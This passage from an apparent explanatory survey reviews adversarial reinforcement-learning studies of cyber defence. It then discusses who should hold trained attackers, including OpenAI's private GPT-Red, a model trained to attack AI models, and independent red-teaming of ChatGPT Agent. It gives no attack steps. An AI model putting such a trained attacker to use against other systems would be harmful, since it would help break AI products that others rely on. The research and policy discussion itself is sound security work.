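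The false-alarm rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because each game lasts only 64 steps and a real program runs for far longer. If each 64-step stretch had an independent 1.1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would stop about two-thirds of ordinary programs within 100 stretches (1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). The detector also became slightly worse at recognising unfamiliar attackers late in training, which suggests that even a pool of old opponents doesn't fully prevent forgetting.

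#### Attackers with different goals

A defender may face attackers with different goals. In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) trained defenders against two types of attacker in a simulated network. The ransomware attacker tries to control at least 80% of the machines, while the spy tries to get data from a single valuable one. Some defenders trained against one type, and others faced both in random order. One defender that faced both had a "manager" that switched between two specialised policies.

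The mixed defenders did better on average, though they usually lost. The manager version won 17.6% of its games and the simpler mixed version won 17.25%. The highest win rate against ransomware was 31%, and no defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the spy. The defender's alerts caught only 60% of attacks, which partly explains the poor results. The tests used the same two types of attacker as the training, so they don't show how a mixed defender would handle a third type.

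The defenders' ranking depended on the type of average. The manager version had the best mean score, 383, because a win was worth 5,000 points and a few wins outweighed many small losses. Galinkin and colleagues also averaged only the middle half of each defender's results, which gives a better idea of a typical game. On that measure, the simpler version did better, scoring −326 against the manager version's −370.

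#### When the attacker hardly learns

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker that has to send at least 300 requests to break into a service. The defender can limit traffic, set traps or close the service. It loses 40 points for closing the service and 8 for blocking an ordinary request, so it can't simply shut everyone out.

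The defender learned to combine traps with limits on traffic, and the attacker's success rate stayed near zero. Without traps, the attacker succeeded more often, and the defender had to use stricter limits that blocked more ordinary users. Traps therefore seem to reduce both break-ins and the disruption to ordinary users.

But the two agents were tested only against each other, and the attacker may have been weak. It earned its main reward only after a long series of requests, and Shahid and colleagues found that it learned more slowly when more requests were required. Training a new attacker against the frozen defender, with extra rewards for progress, would help show whether the defence was strong.

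### Who may hold a trained attacker?

Anyone with a trained attacker can use it to test a design or to attack one. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, which *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) compares to locking an elite hacker in a cage. OpenAI says this separation keeps GPT-Red's malicious skills away from people who would misuse them, while its released models still benefit from the training.

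In the Trident project, by contrast, Masukawa and colleagues published their code and attack records. They argue that tests against fixed attackers have made network defences look stronger than they are, and they want other researchers to add more realistic networks and train better defenders. The *MACTA* researchers also published their code, along with trained agents. They acknowledge that someone could use their work to develop attacks, but argue that designers have to understand attacks to build secure systems, and that their agents explore only a computer's cache.

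The two policies are easier to reconcile given what each attacker can do. Trident's planner writes strategies for a simulator, where breaking into a machine is a single action, so a criminal using them would still have to carry out every real break-in. GPT-Red writes text that works on real models, and OpenAI designed it to attack models and tasks it hasn't seen before, so a stolen copy might also work against other companies' products. For physical security, even a simulated attacker could be sensitive. If it had trained on a real plant's layout, its learned strategy would contain a route into the plant.

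Because Trident's materials were public, Rice and colleagues could check how much of the damage a handwritten script could do. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red private, so outsiders can't check its results in this way or use it to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's. OpenAI has described its training method, but few organisations could afford to repeat a run of that size.

Developers can choose arrangements between full release and full secrecy. In 2025, OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent, and the centre's specialists later used their own methods to look for weaknesses in the released version. The owner of an attacker could instead run it on systems that others submit and publish the scores, which are enough to compare designs, without giving anyone a copy. Competitors might not trust a company to test their products fairly,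 so it would be better for an independent laboratory to keep the attacker. The laboratory would need strong security and enough computing power to retrain the attacker for each new system.
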